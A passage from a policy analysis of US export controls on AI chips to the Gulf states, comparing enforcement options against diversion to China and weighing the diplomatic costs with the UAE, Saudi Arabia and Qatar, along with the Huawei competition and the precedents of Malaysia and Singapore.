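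This warning commits Commerce only to "consider" these steps. The rule's summary does not define "tolerate", specify how many cases would count or guarantee the country a chance to respond. A government that refused to act on evidence from BIS would presumably qualify, though it is much less clear whether one with honest but overstretched customs officers would.

Some of the penalties would have little effect in the Gulf. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and its smaller neighbours already need licences, so a new requirement would add nothing unless BIS also became more willing to refuse them. The rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the group that includes Malaysia, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. In the Middle East, that power would matter most for Israel, where buyers currently need no licence.

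A downgrade in export status is a threat mainly to the UAE, since neighbours such as Saudi Arabia are not in Country Group A:5 (Gulf Times, *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*, 2026). Moving the UAE back to its old groups would restrict drones, satellites and other military goods, but would not by itself stop G42 from getting chips without a licence. For that, BIS would also have to change the approved list, and it would then hardly need to downgrade the country.

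Import restrictions would hurt the UAE more, since it is a large supplier of aluminium to the United States. The Commerce Department could not impose most of them alone. It can investigate whether imports threaten national security, but the president decides how to respond, and an emergency import ban also needs a presidential order.

These penalties require the least evidence about any individual and punish the largest number of people who have done nothing wrong, so they work best as threats. Washington has made a very similar threat to the UAE before.

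### Iran and the law of 2007

On 5 June 2006 BIS issued General Order No. 3, which required a licence to send any controlled item to Mayrow General Trading or several related companies in Dubai. BIS said the companies had acquired electronic parts that could be used in roadside bombs against American and allied forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. The order worked much like an Entity List entry. BIS had to extend it to more names before moving the companies to the Entity List in 2008.

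BIS then turned to the countries such traders worked from. In a notice of 26 February 2007, it asked for comments on a new Country Group C, for "destinations of diversion concern". It proposed to judge countries by the volume of goods passing through them, the strength of their export controls and their willingness to help stop shipments. Exports to countries in the group would have faced tighter licensing. BIS named no country in the notice, but the UAE was the obvious candidate.

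Later that year the UAE passed Federal Law No. 13 of 2007, its first general export control law. BIS never adopted the proposal, and Country Group C remains an empty heading in the regulations. The timing suggests that the threat worked, though a 2004 UN Security Council resolution also required the UAE to control sensitive exports.

The UAE's export control law changed more than practice at its ports did. Zawya's *UAE President issues law on commodities subject to import and export control* describes provisions on re-export, transshipment and brokering, the activities that mattered for Iran. The penalty for trading without a licence was at least a year in prison, a fine of 50,000 dirhams (about $14,000), or both, according to Morgan Lewis' *Overview of the UAE's Export Control Regime* (2020). An eight-chip server costs about $400,000 at the price a Chinese buyer agreed to pay for H100s in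 the Malaysian case, so a smuggler who escaped prison could treat that fine as a business expense.

After 2007, trade between Dubai and Iran did not fall sharply until around 2012, when American and European financial sanctions made it difficult for Iranian customers to pay. In 2010 Congress wrote the idea of a "destination of diversion concern" into its Iran sanctions law, but no president appears to have designated one.

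In the earlier case, a threat to the country's status seems to have produced a law within months, but pressure on banks did more to reduce the trade. The effect of the bank pressure is probably more relevant to whether the November 2026 warning will stop chip smuggling.

### Russia and the trade in electronics

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American, British and European officials pressed the UAE to stop traders from re-exporting electronics to Russia. Elizabeth Rosenberg, then a senior Treasury official, said in March 2023 that Emirati companies had sent Russia more than $5 million of US-controlled goods, including semiconductors, between June and November 2022. That is roughly the price of a dozen H100 servers. A few pallets of AI chips can be worth as much as thousands of small shipments of components, so customs officers would have far fewer boxes to find, but each one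 they missed would matter more.

The Treasury sanctioned a series of companies in the UAE. In November 2022, for instance, it blocked two air transport firms there over flights that carried Iranian drones to Russia. US officials kept visiting the country, and from the end of 2023 Washington added to the pressure by threatening foreign banks with sanctions.

The UAE did not adopt the Western sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. It regards itself as bound by UN sanctions, and the UN has imposed none over the invasion. The UAE approved a new schedule of controlled goods in 2025, but the preamble to *Cabinet Resolution No. (156) of 2025* cites only the constitution and earlier Emirati measures, so it does not show that foreign pressure prompted the change.

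The pressure also did not stop Russia from getting parts. From January to October 2023, Russia imported $8.8 billion of materials for military production by all routes, according to a US Senate report that Gerut describes. A Ukrainian government agency found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them from the United States. China and Hong Kong handled much of the trade, which no measure against Dubai could have stopped.

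Washington has more leverage over the UAE with AI chips than it had with the common parts that Russian buyers wanted. Thousands of distributors sell those parts, and the UAE gained little by turning the buyers away. But the Emirati government wants hundreds of thousands of AI chips over several years, almost all from one American designer. It has a strong reason to stop a small trader from endangering that supply, as long as it believes Washington would hold back the next shipment.

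### Malaysia's permits

A government that wants to protect its supply of US chips can also enforce controls itself. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for US-origin high-performance AI chips that leave or pass through the country. It introduced the requirement under American pressure, using a provision of its Strategic Trade Act that covers goods not on its control list.

On 15 October 2026, customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone at Malaysia's main airport. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the servers were being shipped from one Asian country to another without a permit, with papers describing them as electric components. Officials did not name either country, so it is unclear whether the servers were going to China. They linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling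 attempts, including one in June in which customs seized 72 servers.

At about $407,000 each, the 30 servers probably held eight chips apiece. If the 72 servers in the other seizure did too, the two seizures stopped about 800 chips. That is far fewer than the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates reached China in 2025, but more than most of the American prosecutions have physically recovered. Malaysian officers could open the boxes without another government's permission and without proving what anyone in California knew.

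Washington announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia less than three weeks after Malaysia announced the October seizure. A seizure is evidence both that customs officers are looking for diverted chips and that smugglers are using the airport, and BIS evidently gave more weight to the smuggling. Gulf officials may conclude that finding diverted chips is riskier than not looking for them.

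### Could the UAE and Saudi Arabia do the same?

The UAE has a suitable legal framework. The UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (43) of 2021 on the Goods Subject to Non-Proliferation* (2021) replaced a 2007 law and defines transshipment to include goods that move from one ship or aircraft to another while under customs control. Under an implementing regulation, the Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation issues permits that can also cover re-export, transit and brokerage. Brokerage matters because a Dubai trader can arrange a sale from Taiwan to Shenzhen without the chips entering the Emirates.

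This goes further than the system described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's undated *United Arab Emirates Export Control Information*. Those controls applied in the free trade zones, but only nuclear-related goods needed consent for transshipment, so an AI server transshipped through Dubai would not have needed it.

The 2025 schedule determines whether such a server needs an Emirati permit today. The previous schedule, which the Cabinet approved in 2020, drew on the multilateral regimes, according to Janes' *UAE reveals export controls list*. Those regimes lack the American entries for AI chips but have an older one for very fast computers. That entry measures speed on 64-bit numbers, and an eight-chip H100 server probably exceeds its limit. But Nvidia gave up most of the 64-bit speed in its B300 in favour of the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses. If the new schedule also follows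 the regimes, it could cover an H100 server but not a more powerful B300 server.

The UAE could close that gap without a new law. The Cabinet adopted the 2025 schedule on a proposal from the foreign minister and could add US-origin AI chips the same way. Emirati controls already cover some commercial technology. *Navigating Export Controls*, a guide by the law firm Al Tamimi, gives facial recognition and satellite navigation as examples of dual-use goods.

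Saudi Arabia does not seem to have published a permit requirement like Malaysia's. But the customs law shared by the six Gulf monarchies treats false documents as a form of smuggling, so Saudi officers could seize servers labelled as electric components. They would have weaker grounds for seizing them if a trader declared the servers accurately but lacked an American licence, because breaking US law is not in itself an offence in Saudi Arabia.

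Enforcement by the UAE would help most against small traders, whom American investigators find hardest to reach. It would be a less convincing check on G42, because the official with the most say over Emirati security also chairs the company. BIS would have good reason to accept help from Dubai customs and still want its own inventory of the chips in Abu Dhabi.

### The options compared

The speeds below are rough estimates and assume that officials have already agreed to act.

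| Option | Target | Speed | Evidence needed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | Individuals and companies | Years | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of a wilful violation | Strong in the US, weak in the Gulf without an arrest |
| BIS fine | Companies | Months to years | Proof of a violation, but not of intent | Companies with American business to lose |
| Entity List | Named companies and people | Weeks to months | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | Controlled goods from any country, but not yet unnamed subsidiaries |
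| Temporary denial order | Named companies and people | Days | Signs of an imminent violation | US-controlled goods, for up to 180 days at a time |
| Treasury sanctions | Named companies and people | Weeks, or longer if a new order is needed | Reason to believe that the order covers the target | Almost all dealings with Americans, and most dollar payments |
| Secondary sanctions | Foreign banks and business partners | Months | Dealings with a sanctioned party | Transactions with no American product or person |
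| Duties on banks and shippers | All firms of a given type | A year or more for binding rules | None about a particular trader | Payments through American banks, and shippers under US jurisdiction |
| Licence conditions and caps | Large operators | The next licence, or days for a rule change | None | New chips, but not smugglers who lie about the buyer |
| Country penalties | Everyone in the country | Days to months | No fixed standard | Chips, military goods or imports, depending on the penalty |
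| Permits in the Gulf | Traders, brokers and shippers | Months to add chips to the UAE's schedule | A missing permit or false papers | Goods in local ports and free zones |

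## What does tighter enforcement cost in relations with Gulf governments?

Tighter enforcement has so far done little visible damage to Washington's relations with Gulf governments. None of them seems to have cancelled an arms purchase, closed a base or bought Huawei's AI chips because of the controls. Gulf companies have been hurt most, mainly by having to wait for licences. But Washington also needs help from these governments. BIS usually can't inspect a warehouse in Dubai without Emirati cooperation, and since February 2026 the United States has also wanted the UAE's help in a war with Iran.

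### What the Gulf states pay

Delay is the most obvious drawback of tighter enforcement. Six months passed between President Trump's announcement of the UAE and Saudi deals in May 2025 and the first approvals for G42 and Humain. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year, so a buyer that waits six months for a licence loses about half the time in which its chips are the best available. It may also be paying for a building and a power supply that it can't yet use.

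Inspections cost less money, but they raise concerns about sovereignty. The approved recipients in the UAE include the armed forces, and a government that lets American officials count chips in a commercial data centre might still refuse to show them where its military keeps its computers.

The UAE has backed out of buying American technology over conditions before. In December 2021 it suspended talks on buying 50 F-35 fighter jets. An Emirati official cited technical requirements, cost, and restrictions on how the UAE could operate the jets. Leber (2025) writes more bluntly in *Imports and Influence*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that the UAE dropped the purchase rather than address American concerns about its strategic ties with China.

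Gulf officials have said little in public about the chip controls themselves. Emirati officials call the United States their "partner of choice" in AI, and their ambassador in Washington thanked both governments when the first large approvals came through. No Gulf government seems to have commented publicly on the November 2026 rule. That may be because the rule changed little for most Gulf buyers, or because governments with pending licence applications have good reason not to complain.

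### Trade with China, security from the United States

Being told to choose between the United States and China would harm the Gulf states far more than delays or inspections would. The trade totals below are approximate. Figures for trade with China come from Chinese customs, and those for trade with the United States come from US government statistics. The other entries draw mostly on Leber's figures for the six Gulf monarchies.

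| Tie | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Goods trade with the UAE, 2024 | $102 billion | $34 billion |
| Goods trade with Saudi Arabia, 2024 | $107 billion | $26 billion |
| Gulf imports | Nearly tripled since 2008 | Flat since about 2012 |
| Mobile base stations, 2018–2023 | Almost 80% of Gulf imports | No large manufacturer |
| Weapons | Occasional sales, such as missiles to Saudi Arabia | Long-standing supplier with steady sales |
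| Permanent military presence | None | Fifth Fleet in Bahrain, bases in Kuwait and Qatar |

Chinese companies also run data centres and supply telecoms networks in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). When Washington asked G42 to remove Huawei's equipment from its own buildings, the company did so at a price it could afford. Asking a whole country to replace its mobile network would be a much larger request.

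The Gulf states have little reason to choose between the United States and China, since they get different things from each. Leber cites research by Mohammed Alsudairi and Andrea Ghiselli, who found that most Chinese foreign policy experts oppose any military commitment in the Middle East. Saudi commentators don't expect one either, but they find that hinting at a "dash to Beijing" helps win concessions from Washington. American officials should therefore discount such hints somewhat.

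### What Washington stands to lose

The May 2025 agreement reportedly allowed the UAE up to 500,000 chips a year. The servers that Malaysia seized in October 2026 were worth about $51,000 per chip, if each held eight. At that price, a full year's chips would be worth:

500,000 × $51,000 ≈ $25 billion

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2025 was more than twice that. The loss would also be smaller than it looks as long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, because it could sell the same chips to someone else. BIS evidently had competition for chips between the UAE and US buyers in mind in July 2026, when it wrote in the Federal Register that the UAE would get its access "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout".

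Losing investment could hurt more. The UAE has reportedly pledged to invest an extra $1 billion in the United States for every $1 billion of Nvidia chips it can buy, so cancelling a full year's chips might cost another $25 billion. BIS values the UAE's existing direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. That figure is hard to believe, because it would make the UAE a bigger direct investor than Japan, which official US statistics rank first with about $800 billion. BIS may have also counted shares, bonds or promises of future spending.

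Disputes over chips, such as delays in export licences, seem unlikely to do much damage to US military ties with Gulf governments, which have survived more serious strains. Gulf governments kept up joint exercises with American forces while US support for Israel strained relations. After Israel bombed Doha in September 2025, Qatar sought firmer American guarantees.

Smaller kinds of cooperation are easier to withdraw. A customs service can take weeks to answer a request from BIS without announcing any change of policy, and an intelligence service can share a little less. Tighter enforcement could therefore reduce the help Washington gets in catching smugglers. There is no public sign that this has happened in the Gulf, but outsiders probably wouldn't notice if it had.

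Washington could also lose influence over how Gulf data centres are used. BIS can attach conditions to Nvidia's chips that it could not attach to a rival's, such as a ban on training models for Chinese companies. But that loss matters only if Washington uses chip sales to set such conditions, and the published terms of G42's exemption contain no special conditions for AI chips.

### What the Iran war changed

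The war with Iran began in February 2026, and the UAE received its new export status in July. BIS credited the country with "a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American name for the campaign, but did not explain what the UAE had done. Freifeld reported that the country was increasingly important to Washington's Iran strategy.

Before the war, the UAE made most of the requests. In October 2025, Leber wrote that Emirati leaders had not yet persuaded Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to let advanced chips go directly to G42. Lutnick's department approved such sales the next month, so Washington's position had begun to soften before the fighting started. The July rule also refers back to the May 2025 AI agreement. The war therefore can't explain why Washington was willing to sell the UAE chips.

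The war does more to explain the rest of the package. The May 2025 agreement was about AI, whereas the July rule also eased exports of military equipment and satellites. BIS argued in the Federal Register that this would make the Emirati armed forces more useful to the United States in the region. The war probably also explains some of the package's speed, since Emirati officials reportedly took their case straight to the White House after it began.

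The war should also have strengthened Washington's position, because a country within range of Iranian missiles needs American air defences and China was not offering to replace them. Washington seems to have made little use of that advantage. Its main published demand was that G42 and Core42 become American companies by April 2027 or apply again. Neither government has announced an agreement on regular inspections, which would do more to stop diversion than a change of nationality.

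The war also increased a risk of selling chips to the Gulf that is unrelated to China. Data centres are large, fixed targets, and Abu Dhabi is only a few hundred kilometres from Iran. Washington has more to defend in the Gulf as American companies depend more on computers there. Months before the fighting, Leber listed the "geopolitical risk" of putting data centres in the region among the things American officials should weigh.

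### How Saudi Arabia and Qatar may see the UAE's terms

Neither Saudi Arabia nor Qatar appears to have complained publicly about the UAE's better terms, though both have some grounds to. Qatar hosts a large American air base and has been a major non-NATO ally since 2022, and Trump announced the same status for Saudi Arabia in November 2025. Both countries are still on the missile list, so Saudi Arabia's Humain needs a licence for the same chips that the UAE's G42 can buy without one.

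The licence requirement has not stopped Humain from planning to grow. In October 2026 it expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts of computing capacity, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). A GB300 rack draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so 84 megawatts would run at most 600 racks, or about 43,000 processors, and somewhat fewer after allowing for cooling. The expansion is about as big as the allocation Commerce approved for Humain in 2025, if that approval counted single processors.

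Saudi Arabia has been taking on more Chinese partners. *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026) describes Chinese AI, robotaxis and factories arriving in the kingdom. A headline accompanying Al-Monitor's *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026) reported that Saudi Arabia had turned to MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, for an Arabic model. *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (Martin, 2026) calls the Saudi plan an "audacious bet" on joining the United States and China as an AI superpower. Saudi Arabia would find it difficult to pursue that ambition while siding with either country.

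Saudi officials could conclude from the UAE's success that G42 earned its exemption by dropping Chinese suppliers, which would give them reason to tell Humain to keep its distance from companies like MiniMax. If they think the war and the promise of investment mattered more, they would expect to gain little from dropping MiniMax. BIS's published reasons favour the second reading, because BIS mentioned the UAE's export controls, military help and money, but not G42's break with China.

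Qatar's position is less clear. It has no known approval on the scale of Humain's, and its officials have not publicly indicated whether they want the UAE's terms or would accept the same demands to get them.

### Would stricter controls push the Gulf towards Huawei?

By August 2026, Huawei had no confirmed export sales of its Ascend chips after more than a year of trying, although supporters of US chip sales often warn that it will supply the Gulf if the United States won't. In 2025 it offered a couple of thousand processors to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting. It offered only its second-best model because it could not make enough of the better one, the Ascend 910C.

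Huawei's most serious known bid in the region was in Egypt, which is on the same US missile list as Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Huawei proposed to supply 1,408 of its new Ascend 950-series chips for training AI models and another 600 chips, possibly of an older type, for running trained models. It promised to build everything in 12 months.

Huawei advertises 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers for its 950DT, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. That is about half an H100. Even if all the chips were of the newer type, the whole Egyptian order would come to:

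2,008 × 8,000 ≈ 16 million TPP

| Equivalent of Huawei's Egyptian offer | Number |
|---|---|
| H100s | about 1,000 |
| GB300 processors | about 270 to 400, depending on the type of arithmetic |
| Share of Humain's approval for 35,000 GB300s | about 1%, or less if the approval counted modules |

Stan similarly puts the order at a few hundred of Nvidia's top processors. Comparing chips by raw speed slightly overstates how useful Huawei's are, because most developers have written their software for Nvidia's chips and would have to adapt it for Huawei's.

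Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many AI chips Huawei could export. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year and that most or all would go to companies in China. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Even if it managed that, its Chinese customers would probably want nearly all of them. But every H200 that BIS lets a Chinese company buy might free a few Huawei chips for sale abroad.

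Gulf buyers of Huawei chips would also take a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips without the agency's permission could break US rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A company that filled one data centre with Ascend chips might endanger the supply of Nvidia chips to its other data centres.

Huawei could not have replaced the chips that the UAE and Saudi Arabia wanted in 2025 or 2026, but that may change. Arms sales offer a precedent, because China has tended to sell the Gulf states weapons that Washington and its partners had explicitly refused them. Saudi Arabia has bought Chinese long-range ballistic missiles on and off since the 1980s for this reason. The warning that Gulf states will turn to Huawei would be much more persuasive if Washington refused to sell them chips at all and Huawei had enough good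 ones to offer, but neither is true at present.

A government can benefit from a Huawei bid even if it never intends to accept it. Within days of Huawei's offer to Egypt becoming public, the State Department was trying to assemble a competing offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Xi Jinping visited Cairo on 1 September and agreed with President Sisi to expand cooperation on AI, but the big technology deal went to the American side, according to the title of Lee (2026), *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*. Gulf officials will have noticed how quickly Washington moved.

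Chip controls also have less effect on China's AI models, the part of its AI industry that is doing best in the region. DeepSeek gives away its models, and Aramco Digital already runs them in Saudi Arabia. The Week suggests that cheap, open Chinese models offer the Gulf states AI without geopolitical entanglements, and that a policy built around chips may struggle to respond. Refusing to sell Nvidia's chips would make these models harder to run, but customers who were sold more chips could still choose Chinese models over American ones.

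### Does the Gulf's need for chips give Washington leverage?

The same facts that weaken the warning about Huawei suggest that Washington can demand strict terms. If the Gulf states can't get hundreds of thousands of good chips anywhere else, they should be willing to accept those terms.

The prospect of losing American chips seems to have changed how both G42 and KAUST behaved. G42, the best test so far, gave up Chinese suppliers and shareholdings before it had received chips in large numbers. KAUST's president also signalled that he was willing to cut ties with China.

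It had much less effect on what the UAE did. G42's Chinese investments passed to another company under the same sheikh. After Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE's industry minister led a high-level delegation to China to promote economic cooperation, according to Leber. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, met China's science minister at a conference in Shanghai and later discussed "practical cooperation" on AI with the Chinese ambassador. Beijing barely protested at G42's supposed change of sides. A profile of Sheikh Tahnoon in *Wired* raised the possibility that the two governments had a "backdoor understanding".

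The F-35 talks ended differently. The UAE has no reasonable substitute for Nvidia's chips, but it had one for the jets, and it ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France in the month it suspended the talks. Washington's concerns about the F-35 also extended to the country's telecoms network and its strategic relationship with China, whereas most of the terms for chips applied to one company's suppliers and customers. Washington probably has enough leverage to get a Gulf company to accept an inspector, but not to get a Gulf government to give up China, its largest trading partner.

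Washington has the most leverage before the chips are delivered and less once they are running in Abu Dhabi. It regains some every few years, when owners want to replace outdated chips. But the July exemption removed the routine licensing decision in which BIS could refuse G42. Until the April 2027 deadline, BIS could get new terms only by taking away something G42 already has, which is more hostile than delaying a licence.

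### What being singled out cost Singapore and Malaysia

The November 2026 rule offers some early evidence of how governments react when Washington publicly names them as diversion risks. The evidence covers only about three weeks, and Singapore and Malaysia differ from the Gulf states in many ways. But like the Gulf states, they trade heavily with China and have big plans for data centres.

Singapore was most concerned about its reputation. On the day of the announcement, its government called the country "a trusted international business hub" with a strong rule of law, and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said her government was talking to US officials about the licence rules and continuing its own investigation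 of Megaspeed (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*).

Malaysia had more investment at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion for data centres since 2021, and analysts warned that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government told operators to comply within two days of the announcement.

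Two weeks later, on 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but would not agree to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said Malaysia had "no other choice" but to accept the American terms if it wanted to develop its semiconductor and electronics industries. His remarks appear in The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

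Anwar described the American condition as a requirement that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. The November rule instead controls advanced chips sent to Malaysia, whoever makes them. He may have been referring to separate trade negotiations, or have confused them with the rule. His position still resembles the Emirati one of accepting conditions on American technology while continuing to trade with China.

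Neither government retaliated or stopped working with American investigators. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country was "prepared" for the rule and would look more closely at data centres, because it did not want to be a hub for sending goods on to China. The evidence so far suggests that a country with no other source of chips will tolerate being named.

The cost may come later, as lost investment. Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) expected damage to reputations, and Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, wrote that the crackdown "could snuff out the region's data centre boom". A developer choosing between Johor and Abu Dhabi must now consider that BIS has called Johor a diversion risk and upgraded Abu Dhabi. The Gulf states could gain from that, but it also gives them more to lose if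 BIS ever calls them a diversion risk.

BIS also put Indonesia on the list even though it had cooperated with the US. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials had raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks with no chips in them. A Gulf customs chief might reasonably ask what his country would get for doing the same. BIS could answer that by publishing what a country has to do to get off the list.

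### The arguments for selling and for restricting

The Trump administration argues that selling chips helps build alliances. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said that the Gulf deals would "box out China from the Middle East". On this view, a country whose data centres run on American chips will also tend to use American software and cloud services, and its government will have reason to stay close to Washington. BIS made a similar argument for the UAE in July, with more emphasis on defence and investment. In the Emirati press, Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* presented the easier access as a boost to AI, energy, space and infrastructure projects.

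This case is partly convincing, because Nvidia's chips have kept Huawei's out of the Gulf's largest AI projects, as far as anyone has confirmed. But the Gulf also buys Chinese base stations and cars, and selling it American chips seems unlikely to reduce those purchases. Chinese cars made up nearly 14% of the Gulf monarchies' car imports by value from 2021 to 2024, up from almost nothing a decade earlier.

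Senator Elizabeth Warren, the most prominent critic of the July rule, begins by pointing out that the UAE has not joined any of the international export control regimes. Members of Congress have also called on the UAE to choose sides before it receives the best American technology. There is a diplomatic case for restriction too, because if Washington gives its best terms to a government that has not met the usual standard, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have less reason to try to meet it.

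The demand that the UAE choose between the United States and China is the weakest part of that case, because the UAE will almost certainly refuse and Washington would then have to withhold the chips or back down. The demand for better export controls is much more practical. The UAE could meet it without giving up any lawful trade with China, and better controls would address diversion directly.

Leber disagrees with both camps about what chip sales can achieve. He expects the Gulf states to keep relying on American protection and Chinese trade whatever Washington does about AI. He would judge each deal by whether the United States can keep the data safe from surveillance, what new risks the data centres create, and whether the technology would feed regional conflicts or repression. These tests seem right to me for setting the terms of a sale, though not for deciding every one. A promise of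 inspections is more useful to Washington than a promise of friendship, and Gulf governments have so far found inspections easier to promise.
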